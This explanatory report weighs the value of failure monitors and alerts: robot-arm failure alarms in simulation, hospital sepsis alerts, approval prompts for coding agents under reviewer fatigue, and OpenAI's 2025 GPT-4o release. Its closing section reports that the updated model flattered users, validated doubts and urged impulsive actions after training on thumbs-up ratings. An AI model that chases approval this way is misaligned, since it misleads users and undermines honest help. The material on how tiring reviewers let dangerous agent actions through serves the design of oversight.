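A failure alarm can save a robot's attempt at a task only if it comes while recovery is still physically possible. Once an arm has dropped a block out of its own reach, for example, the only option is to reset the scene and start again. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), of the Australian research agency CSIRO, measured how long a failing robot can still be helped and whether acting on alarms is worthwhile.

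The experiments used two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The tasks came from LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated object-handling benchmark, and LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances such as sensor noise. Each attempt could last up to 220 steps. Of 1,562 attempts, 262 failed, all by running out of time.

A simulator can return exactly to an earlier moment, so the researchers could branch attempts much as Zhang and colleagues did with household agents. They saved the state every 8 or 10 steps, went back to 10,083 of the saved states, and ran the rest of the attempt several times from each, for 128,340 branches in all. In some branches the robot continued as before. In others it first followed a fixed recovery script of 20 to 30 steps, in which it froze, lowered and opened its gripper if it had been gripping, and pulled back before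 the model took over again. For a third response, stopping and resetting the scene, the researchers calculated how much would be lost from the records instead of running it. They assumed that software acts on every alarm immediately.

### The recoverability horizon

The recoverability horizon is the last moment at which an available response still has a set chance of success:

horizon = the latest step t at which max_a Q(a, t) ≥ τ

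Here Q(a, t) is the chance that response a, started at step t, completes the task before the time runs out. The required chance is τ, which is 50% in the main analysis. If no step qualifies, the attempt has no horizon. The researchers estimated each chance from 4 to 16 branches and used a deliberately low estimate, so two successes in four branches did not count as a 50% chance.

The horizon depends on which responses are available. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 of its 481 attempts on LIBERO-Plus. When the robot could only continue, 14 of those failures had a recoverable moment, and their median horizon was step 44. When it could also use the script, 34 failures had one. The other 32 had no recoverable moment under either response, so even a perfect alarm could not have given those attempts a 50% chance of success.

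The script did not help everywhere, as the counts for each response on its own show:

| Model and tasks | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Spatial, random noise added to its movements | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| The same with more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

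In the last two rows, the script made the results worse, probably because the noise had caused many of these failures and the model could often finish the task from where it was. The script used up steps and sometimes made the robot let go of an object. For π0.5, the script left the count unchanged but moved the typical horizon earlier, from step 90 to step 70. The harm comes from using the script after every alarm. Adding a response as an option can't shorten the horizon, because the software could always ignore it.

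The time limit also matters. *RESETTLE* (2026), which tests another recovery method for robots, describes cases where the intervention came with too little time left to finish the task. A longer limit might have moved the horizon in these cases, even with the same robot and alarm.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Stopping a robot's failing attempt early saves time even when the attempt can't be rescued, but every false alarm ends an attempt that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out how many false alarms an operator can accept when the response to an alarm is to stop and reset.

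They measured all costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth of a reset. The monitor in their main example raises an alarm when the gripper has barely moved for some time. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the inputs were:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Share of attempts that fail if nobody intervenes | 13.7% |
| k | Share of those failures that set off the alarm | 87.9% |
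| T_fail | Length of a failed attempt | 220 steps |
| t_fail | Average time of the alarm in a failed attempt | Step 133 |
| T_ok | Average length that wrongly stopped attempts would have had | 116 steps |
| t_ok | Average time of a false alarm | Step 62 |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.00103 resets |
| C_never | Average cost of completing a task if nobody ever intervenes | 0.297 resets |

A correct alarm saves the 87 steps that the robot would have wasted. This saving, c × (T_fail − t_fail), is equivalent to 0.09 resets. The alarm doesn't save the reset itself, because a failed attempt ends in one anyway.

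A false alarm loses nearly 14 times as much as a correct alarm saves. It requires one reset and then repeating the task, which adds C_never, or 0.297 resets, on average. Stopping the attempt early saves only its remaining 54 steps, worth 0.056 resets. The net loss is 1 − 0.056 + 0.297, or 1.241 resets.

At break-even, the savings from correct alarms equal the losses from false ones. If f is the false-alarm rate, this means:

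p × k × (saving per correct alarm) = (1 − p) × f × (cost per false alarm)

Solving for f gives the break-even rate:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × k·c·(T_fail − t_fail) / [1 − c·(T_ok − t_ok) + C_never]

With the values in the table, the savings come to 0.0125 resets for every attempt that would have succeeded. Dividing by 1.241 gives a maximum acceptable false-alarm rate of 1.01%. The monitor's rate was 7.25%, about seven times that limit. The researchers had set its alarm level to give a 5% rate on other attempts, which would also have been too high.

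In 1,000 attempts, this monitor would stop about 121 failing ones, saving 11 resets' worth of time. It would also stop 63 attempts that were going to succeed, losing 78 resets' worth. Each completed task would take 0.0835 resets' worth of time more than with no monitor (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139), an increase of 28%.

Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate of no more than 2.8–3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% with π0.5.

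### What the costs leave out

These results depend on costs the researchers chose rather than measured on working robots. They repeated the calculation with a typical successful attempt costing from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and the monitor cost more than it saved each time. By the same formula, the monitor would break even if a successful attempt cost about 1.3 resets. A robot that can tidy its own workspace in a few seconds might reach that point, but one that has to wait for a technician would not.

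The damage a failure does matters even more. Every failure in the study was a timeout, so a late or missing alarm wasted time but broke nothing. Suppose each failure also did damage equal to D resets, and the alarm always came early enough to prevent it. With D added to both the saving and the cost of never intervening, the monitor with a 7.25% false-alarm rate would break even at a D of about 0.6. An alarm that is useless in the simulation could therefore be well worth having on a robot that handles glassware, provided it came before the glass fell. A monitor that typically raises no alarm until step 133 might be too late.

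### Good scores without savings

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then compared the usual ways of judging a monitor with the monitor's decision value. They used five monitors: two simple movement checks, a measure of how much π0.5's proposed movements differed from one another, and two small networks that read OpenVLA-OFT's internal activity and were modelled on an earlier detector, SAFE. They tested each monitor in up to four conditions, which gave 15 combinations of monitor and condition.

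Each combination was scored on five measures of detection or timing. Three were versions of AUROC. The fourth, from *VLA-FAIL* by Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), accounts for how early a monitor detects failures. The fifth was the share of alarms that came at or before the recoverability horizon. A monitor passed if its entire 95% confidence interval was better than a reference value.

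The monitors passed in 61 of these 75 verdicts. None of the 15 combinations passed when the test was instead whether stopping and resetting at each alarm was better than never intervening. The 75 verdicts overlap heavily, so they are not independent, but the contrast is hard to explain by chance.

One reason for the high scores is that every failed attempt lasted exactly 220 steps. A score that only counted steps had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on whole attempts. When the comparison was limited to the early part of each attempt, the AUROC of the main movement check fell from 0.979 to 0.637. A developer who calculates AUROC over complete recordings may therefore be measuring how long the robot took.

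Alarm levels also transferred poorly. The researchers set one SAFE-style network to a 5% false-alarm rate, but it averaged 26.5% on new tasks. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports a similar problem with another monitor. Its AUROC was 0.972 on attempts with part of the image blocked, but it averaged 3.32 warnings per attempt when the image was clear. Some of these warnings may have been correct, because the robot also failed many clear-image attempts.

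A rule that used no sensors and stopped any attempt still running at step 168 did better than the main movement check. It was 0.0038 resets per completed task worse than never intervening, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also tried choosing the alarm level that minimised this measure, with either a reset or the script as the response. In five of eight cases, the chosen level produced no alarms on new attempts. None of the other three did clearly better than leaving the robot alone.

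### Comparing alarms with chance

When the robot could only continue, each monitor's alarm came after the horizon, and therefore too late, in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. For OpenVLA-OFT, however, an alarm at a random step would also be late about 73% of the time. The typical horizon on LIBERO-Plus is at step 44 of 220, so most of the attempt falls after it. The timing of the SAFE-style monitors on LIBERO-Plus tasks was within the range expected from random alarms.

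A developer should therefore compare a monitor's timing with that of random alarms before blaming the monitor. However, this comparison can't show that the monitor is worth using. Five of the 15 combinations cost less than random alarms raised at the same rate, but so did a deliberately reversed version of the movement check, in all four conditions. Random resets cost so much that even a bad monitor can cost less. Never intervening is the better standard because it is what the operator would do without a monitor.

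### Where acting on alarms paid

As with software agents, monitors did better when failures were common. With noise added to OpenVLA-OFT's movements, a SAFE-style monitor did better than never intervening in three of six tests. The largest saving was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a condition where 34% of attempts failed. That is about one failure for every two successes, compared with one for every six on LIBERO-Plus. The evidence is weak because each test used only three tasks new to the monitor, and the savings did not meet the stricter standard used for the 0-of-15 result.

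Changing the response to an alarm can help more than changing the monitor. When the same alarms triggered the recovery script instead of a reset, the penalty they added fell by a factor of between 3 and 13. This reduction still wasn't enough to show a benefit on LIBERO-Plus, but the script was crude, and other teams have had more success with gentler responses.

In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) had the robot arm retrace its recent movements after an alarm and then let the model try again. On LIBERO-Long, a set of longer tasks, this cut three models' failures by 19–48%. The most improved model's success rate rose from 85.3% to 92.4%. They tuned the method partly on the same runs, but on runs not used for tuning, two of the models still gained more than 7 percentage points and the third gained 0.7.

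They also allowed twice the usual number of steps, so a robot that backed up had time to finish. Gains were smaller on shorter tasks, which had few failures to rescue. On one set, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so turning 1% of its successes into failures would have outweighed rescuing every failure.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, used GPT-6 Astra to supervise a robot model. When progress stalled, the supervisor first reworded the instruction and moved the arm itself only if that failed. In 200 simulated kitchen scenes, the robot's success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.5%, with 37 failures rescued and 11 successes lost. Recovery was still the weak point, as a separate check of 35 failed skill attempts, such as missed grasps, found that 22 still did not reach their goal after the supervisor stepped in.

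There is less evidence from physical robots. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes 40 trials of a robot packing reels. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13. The monitor raised no false alarms, but 40 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent, which was enough to make the CSIRO monitors unprofitable.

In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm carrying a box on a flat tray at full speed. They replayed each failing movement with an emergency stop at different moments to find the alarm deadline, the last moment when stopping kept the box from falling. They counted any later alarm as a false positive, even if the box did fall.

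In one demonstration, the box would have fallen 0.86 seconds into a 1.2-second movement. The robot slowed down as the predicted risk rose and finished safely in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. When the robot responds by slowing down, a false alarm delays it by a fraction of a second instead of causing a reset, so an operator could tolerate far more false alarms.

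## Alerts sent to busy people: sepsis warnings and coding-agent approvals

In the experiments above, other software responded at once when a software agent or a robot set off an alarm. A hospital alarm instead reaches a nurse or doctor who has other patients and may already suspect the problem. The best-studied example is the warning for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

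A sepsis alert helps staff decide whether to examine a patient now or wait for the next round. They can then test the blood for lactate (a sign that organs are short of oxygen), take cultures to look for bacteria, give fluids and start antibiotics. A nurse can begin the assessment, but a doctor usually has to order the antibiotics, and all of this should happen within hours. A false alarm takes staff time and sometimes leads to antibiotics that the patient didn't need.

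### An alarm that followed the doctors

Epic Systems, a US company that makes electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model scores every patient's risk from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

They compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of these stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic's own figure was roughly 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a textbook chapter. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

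Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers too imprecise to matter clinically. The model's performance also depends on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several outside tests.

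AUROC doesn't measure how often an alert flagged a problem clinicians had not acted on. The Michigan alerts covered 843 sepsis cases, but in 660 of them the patient received timely antibiotics. Treatment was late in the other 183, about one in every 38 flagged stays.

Later work suggests why the alerts added so little. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before a patient had received any tests or treatment for sepsis. A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, gives the model's score as 87% with all the data, 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These scores are presumably AUROCs, for which chance is 50%.

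When a doctor suspects an infection and orders tests and drugs, those orders go into the record and raise the patient's risk score. The model can then predict sepsis well without giving the doctor any new information. The same problem arises when an AI system reads the same X-ray as the physician it is supposed to help.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers often judge a predictor by its net benefit, which puts correct alerts and false alarms on one scale. It comes from decision curve analysis, a method that plots this quantity over a range of action thresholds:

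net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

N is the number of patients, TP the number of true positives (flagged patients who have the condition), FP the number of false positives, and p_t the action threshold. The last factor is the odds at the threshold, and it measures the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of responding to a real case. Suppose that benefit is 1 and the harm of a needless response is h. At the threshold, acting and not acting are equally good, so p_t × 1 = (1 − p_t) × h, and h = p_t / (1 − p_t). A doctor whose threshold for examining a patient is a 10% risk of sepsis therefore treats finding one case as worth nine needless examinations.

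With that 10% threshold, the 2021 Michigan figures give:

843 / 38,455 − (6,128 / 38,455) × 1/9 = 0.0219 − 0.0177 = 0.0042

So the alerts were worth as much as finding about four sepsis cases per 1,000 stays with no false alarms. Ignoring every alert has a net benefit of 0, which is better than the −0.037 from examining every patient, so the alerts' decision value is also 0.0042, measured in cases found.

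The formula counts a correct alert as a full benefit even if the doctor is already treating the patient. If only the 183 cases treated late counted as benefits and every other alert counted as a false alarm, the net benefit would be −0.015. That is too harsh, since a redundant alert on a septic patient probably wastes less time than a false one and may speed up care a little. But whether the net benefit is positive or negative depends on what the clinicians already knew, which the usual calculation leaves out.

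Net benefit is positive exactly when the share of flagged patients who have the condition is above the risk threshold at which staff would act. This share was 12% for the 2021 alerts, so a hospital with a 15% threshold should have ignored them.

### The revised model

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. Hospitals train it on their own records, and by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still used version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test described here so far. It covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, and both versions scored the same patients.

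Version 2 had a higher AUROC everywhere, between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Wong and colleagues also repeated the test using only predictions from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03, so the new version seems to do more than follow the doctors' suspicions.

To compare the sites, they set each alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

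| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged visits with sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | Median lead over clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

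MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If staff at all four hospitals would act at a 20% risk of sepsis, the alert has a positive net benefit in Oregon and at Emory, roughly none at MetroHealth, and a negative one at Michigan. The score threshold needed to detect 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

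The two columns on alerts apply to different decisions. A hospital that keeps flagged patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay can count each flagged visit once, and 13% to 26% of those flags are correct. A nurse deciding whether to go to a bedside needs to know whether the patient will become septic soon. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff must handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops within 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts, but the remaining ones are no more accurate.

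The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the alert would catch about 42% of cases there, although many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert.

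Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts helped patients. A median lead of several hours gives clinicians time to act, but it applies only to the cases the model caught. Even when a warning is early and accurate, clinicians may not respond sooner.

### What the alerts did for patients

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University that clinicians are supposed to confirm or dismiss. In a 2022 study in *Nature Medicine*, patients with sepsis did better when a clinician confirmed the alert promptly. The 2026 commentary reports lower mortality, shorter organ failure and faster antibiotics, and largely credits the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design the system.

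The commentary calls this study a trial, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, classifies it as a cohort study, meaning that nobody randomly assigned patients to prompt or late confirmation. Clinicians may confirm an alert fastest when the patient is obviously septic or the ward is quiet, and a quiet ward could itself improve survival. The result fits the idea that an alert helps only when someone acts on it, but it does not prove that faster confirmation saved the patients.

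The SCREEN trial, which Arabi and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025, provides randomised evidence on mortality. It covered 60,055 patients on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia from 2019 to 2021. The alert was much simpler than Epic's model and appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure, and an altered mental state.

At first, the software recorded alerts on all the wards but did not display them to staff. Groups of wards then switched to visible alerts at different times, in random order. This stepped-wedge design lets a hospital introduce something everywhere while still comparing wards that have it with wards that don't. Its weakness is that visible alerts occur mostly in the later months, so anything else that changes over time can distort the comparison.

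According to Critical Care Reviews' summary of the trial, 3.2% of patients with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those without. However, the pandemic began partway through the trial, and 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. After adjustment for ward and time period, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%), or about one death avoided for every 206 patients screened.

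Adjusting is reasonable, because a sicker group of patients would hide a real benefit in the raw figures. But the whole mortality benefit depends on the adjustment being right. Even after adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts had more emergency resuscitation calls, more new dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use. More aggressive treatment could have caused some of this, and so could differences between the patients that the adjustment didn't capture.

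The trial also recorded what staff did about the alerts, which few studies of prediction models do. Among patients who triggered one:

| What staff did | Visible alert | Silent alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse acknowledged the alert | 73% | 12% |
| Doctor acknowledged the alert | 72% | 13% |
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14% | 10% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14% | 7% |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60% | 50% |
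| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 81% | 72% |

Some patients in the silent group had moved between wards, which is probably why staff acknowledged any of those alerts. The visible group's rate is still strikingly high compared with one US health system in 2023, where staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts, according to the commentary. NEJM Journal Watch notes that ward staff in Saudi Arabia had training on the alerts, and that the hospitals expected them to acknowledge each one and document a response.

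Most acknowledged alerts did not appear to change treatment. When the alert was visible, about 8 more patients in 100 received fluids within 12 hours, and 4 more had a lactate test. In most cases staff presumably looked at the patient and decided that nothing more was needed, or had already done it. That is sensible when an alert is usually wrong, but it means that a hospital's acknowledgement rate is not a measure of realised value.

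Other studies also find modest changes in treatment. In a single-centre randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department with a machine-learning alert, and about 60% without it. There is also some evidence in favour of Epic's model, despite its poor scores. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which patients whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. A mediocre predictor can have positive realised value if its alerts reach the right person when they would otherwise have waited to act.

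There is fairly good evidence that sepsis alerts speed up treatment for some patients. The evidence that they save lives is weaker because it rests largely on an adjusted estimate from SCREEN and a non-randomised comparison from TREWS. The Thai trial appears in a 2025 review of 11 studies, only three of which examined more than prediction accuracy.

### Switching an alert off

A hospital also has to decide whether to keep an alert running. In 2020, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts after the pandemic changed the mix of patients. When a model is trained on earlier patients, its predictions are unreliable for a ward full of people with a new infection, many of them feverish and breathing fast.

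This decision applied to the model as a whole rather than to any one patient, and the hospital could carry it out itself and reverse it later. It probably did little harm. If the 2021 results are a guide, the alerts identified a late-treated sepsis case in fewer than 5 of every 1,000 stays, while adding work for staff who had no time to spare.

*Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends that hospitals decide when they would withdraw a tool before adopting it. Otherwise, they tend to argue about withdrawing it only once the problem is too large to deny. The chapter also suggests tracking how often clinicians reject a tool's advice. A high rejection rate can mean the tool is inaccurate and staff have noticed, or that it is accurate but presents its advice badly. These problems need different remedies, and neither shows up in a chart of the model's accuracy.

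### Why a working alarm can look wrong

Even if a hospital monitors its model's accuracy and has a rule for withdrawing the model, the rule can lead to the wrong decision if clinicians respond to the predictions, because their response changes the outcomes. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with a model that predicts whether a patient will need to return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians can respond by booking a follow-up appointment five days after discharge.

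In an invented example, the model flags 1,000 patients, 400 of whom would be readmitted without a follow-up appointment. Clinicians book appointments for all 1,000, which prevents half of those readmissions. Only 200 patients are readmitted, so the share of flags that look correct falls from 40% to 20%. If the hospital's rule is to withdraw the model below 30%, it will do so even though acting on the flags prevented 200 readmissions.

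A team that checks only untreated patients can overestimate how safe a low score is. Clinicians may still book appointments for the low-scored patients who worry them most, which leaves an untreated group that is healthier than low-scored patients in general.

With sepsis, the bias can also favor the model. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Untreated patients with sepsis don't count as cases, so missing them doesn't lower the model's measured performance.

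Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates after the switch to version 2, which they found somewhat reassuring. But all four health systems had been using version 1 alerts, so the earlier rates could contain the same bias. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

A silent alert is the cleanest way to avoid the problem because clinicians don't see it, so hospitals can observe what happens to flagged patients without the alert influencing their care. The control wards in SCREEN used silent alerts. Feng and colleagues consider two alternatives for a model already in use. The hospital can assign the response at random for some patients, or it can use ordinary records and correct statistically for who received treatment. Random assignment is easier to defend for a follow-up appointment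 of uncertain value than for antibiotics in suspected sepsis. The statistical correction fails if clinicians treat every high-risk patient, because there are no untreated high-risk patients for comparison.

Whoever monitors the model must also choose what should set off an alarm. Feng and colleagues compare tracking average accuracy, tracking accuracy within chosen groups of patients, and checking whether predictions are too extreme for any group. Average accuracy is the easiest to explain to a hospital committee but can hide a failure in one group. The last check is the strictest and can detect a problem sooner, but it may raise an alarm over a very small group or a flaw that was there from the start.

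### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is hard to avoid when the problem being monitored is rare. In cybersecurity, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operation where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. Analysts in this position skim by severity label or write rules that suppress whole categories of alerts, which saves time but can hide a real attack.

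The decision-value formula for a single alert doesn't include the alert's effect on later ones. In the refund example, a review cost $4 however many reviews came before it. But if attention runs out, each extra alert makes the reader less reliable on every later one, so an alert that would be worth reading on its own may be worth suppressing.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent can edit files, run commands and deploy new software. Many agents pause before a risky action and ask for approval from the user, who has the authority to stop it. Timing is less of a problem than in a hospital, because the agent waits for an answer. But the user wants the task finished, and rejecting an action means working out what the agent should do instead.

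The approval rate alone is not enough to judge such a system. A rate of 95% could come from careful users whose agent proposes something bad one time in 20, or from users who click "approve" without reading while the agent proposes something bad much more often. To distinguish these cases, a developer could have independent reviewers examine a sample of approved actions, or insert harmless test actions that any attentive user would reject. If users approve the test actions, the prompts have little realised value, even if the system chooses well when to ask.

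Software libraries for building agents usually include a way to pause for human approval, but the developer has to decide which actions trigger it. The obvious cautious choice is to require approval for every action. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simulation with no human participants to show how that could backfire.

Turan wrote 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many deliberately hard to judge. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, so 83 were dangerous to run automatically. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score ran automatically, and the others went to a simulated reviewer.

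He first assumed a perfect reviewer and assigned a penalty of 1 to an unnecessary prompt, 5 to running an action that needed approval, and 50 to running one that should be blocked. With these penalties, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a block-level action is above 2%. The risk scores were not good enough to identify actions safer than that, so the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything.

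Then he made the reviewer tire. If C is the reviewer's capacity and ℓ the number of reviews so far, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by 2 percentage points per review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays. If all 125 actions go to the reviewer, the reviewer catches only one in five of the dangerous actions among about the last 60.

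A dangerous action can get through because the software never asks about it or because the tired reviewer approves it. Asking less often increases the first kind of error and reduces the second. Turan tried different alert levels to find the best balance:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
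| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions got through when the software escalated 64% of all actions, compared with about 47 when the reviewer saw everything. With partial escalation, the software ran some dangerous actions without asking, but only about 15 reviews took place at the lowest reliability.

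The table also suggests that adding reviewer capacity can help more than choosing the alert level well. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who sees every action lets through 39%, slightly better than the best result for a reviewer with a capacity of 25. A team might add capacity by splitting reviews between two people or spreading them over more days, though the simulation doesn't include a second reviewer or recovery with rest.

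Turan says the pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire as they work. If their attention didn't decline, escalating everything would let no dangerous actions through in this model. He chose the capacity, the rate of decline and the 20% floor himself, and no one has fitted them to real reviewers. Real people also make mistakes when fresh, so the share of dangerous actions they let through could be higher than in the simulation.

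The labels are uncertain too. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one focused on compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Hospitals can at least adopt a shared definition of sepsis, even if they argue about it, but whether an agent may install a new package without asking depends partly on how much risk the user will accept.

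Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's test were dangerous, which must be far more than in ordinary coding work. When nearly everything an agent proposes is harmless, a developer can probably remove many routine approval prompts while letting through few additional dangerous actions. The case for asking less often is therefore stronger in ordinary work than in the test, provided the software can recognise the routine actions. On Turan's difficult examples it mostly couldn't, and the best policy there still sent 80 of the 125 actions to a reviewer who was fully reliable for only the first 25.

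## Release and rollback: GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

The decision to release a new version of a chatbot changes the answers every user gets, whereas an approval prompt covers one action by one agent. The developer can hold the new version back before release, or return users to the old version afterwards (a rollback).

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of a change that made its product worse. Most of OpenAI's tests gave good results for an update that the company should have held back. Anthropic's users complained for weeks before its engineers knew what to fix. The accounts show which tests existed and what staff decided, but the companies wrote them, so outsiders can't check the results.

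### The checks before the GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

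The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

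| Check before release | What it covered | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no problem |
| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model | Some said it felt slightly off, and some disliked the change in tone |
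| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time, and company researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. No one had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy either, so they could report only a general unease.

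OpenAI then had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and a week later said this was the wrong decision.

### Good ratings and flattery

Among other things, the A/B test measured the rate of thumbs-up ratings, which the update's training had just been rewarding. A model would do well on this measure whether it had learned to help people or to flatter them, so adding more users would not have fixed the test.

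Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of proposed updates are too sycophantic to release. Users favour 80% of the sycophantic updates in an A/B test and 70% of the sound ones. After a favourable result, the probability that an update is sycophantic is:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 11%

The good result has slightly raised the probability that the update is sycophantic. Suppose that testers find something off in 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones, and that within each kind of update their reactions are independent of the users'. If testers find something off in this update, the probability rises further, to 28%.

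If releasing a sycophantic update does five times as much harm as delaying it for repairs, the action threshold is a 20% probability that the update is sycophantic. The company should launch if it has only the A/B result, but hold the update once the testers have complained. A vague impression from testers can be enough to change the decision, because a delay of a few weeks does little harm compared with the harm it may prevent.

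But it depends on how often the testers complain about sound updates. If they complained about half of them, the same complaint would put the probability at only 13%, and launching would be right. OpenAI doesn't report this rate, and the five major updates it had made to GPT-4o in a year would be too few to estimate it well. A company could start recording its testers' verdict before each launch and compare it with what users report a month later.

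### Five days in April

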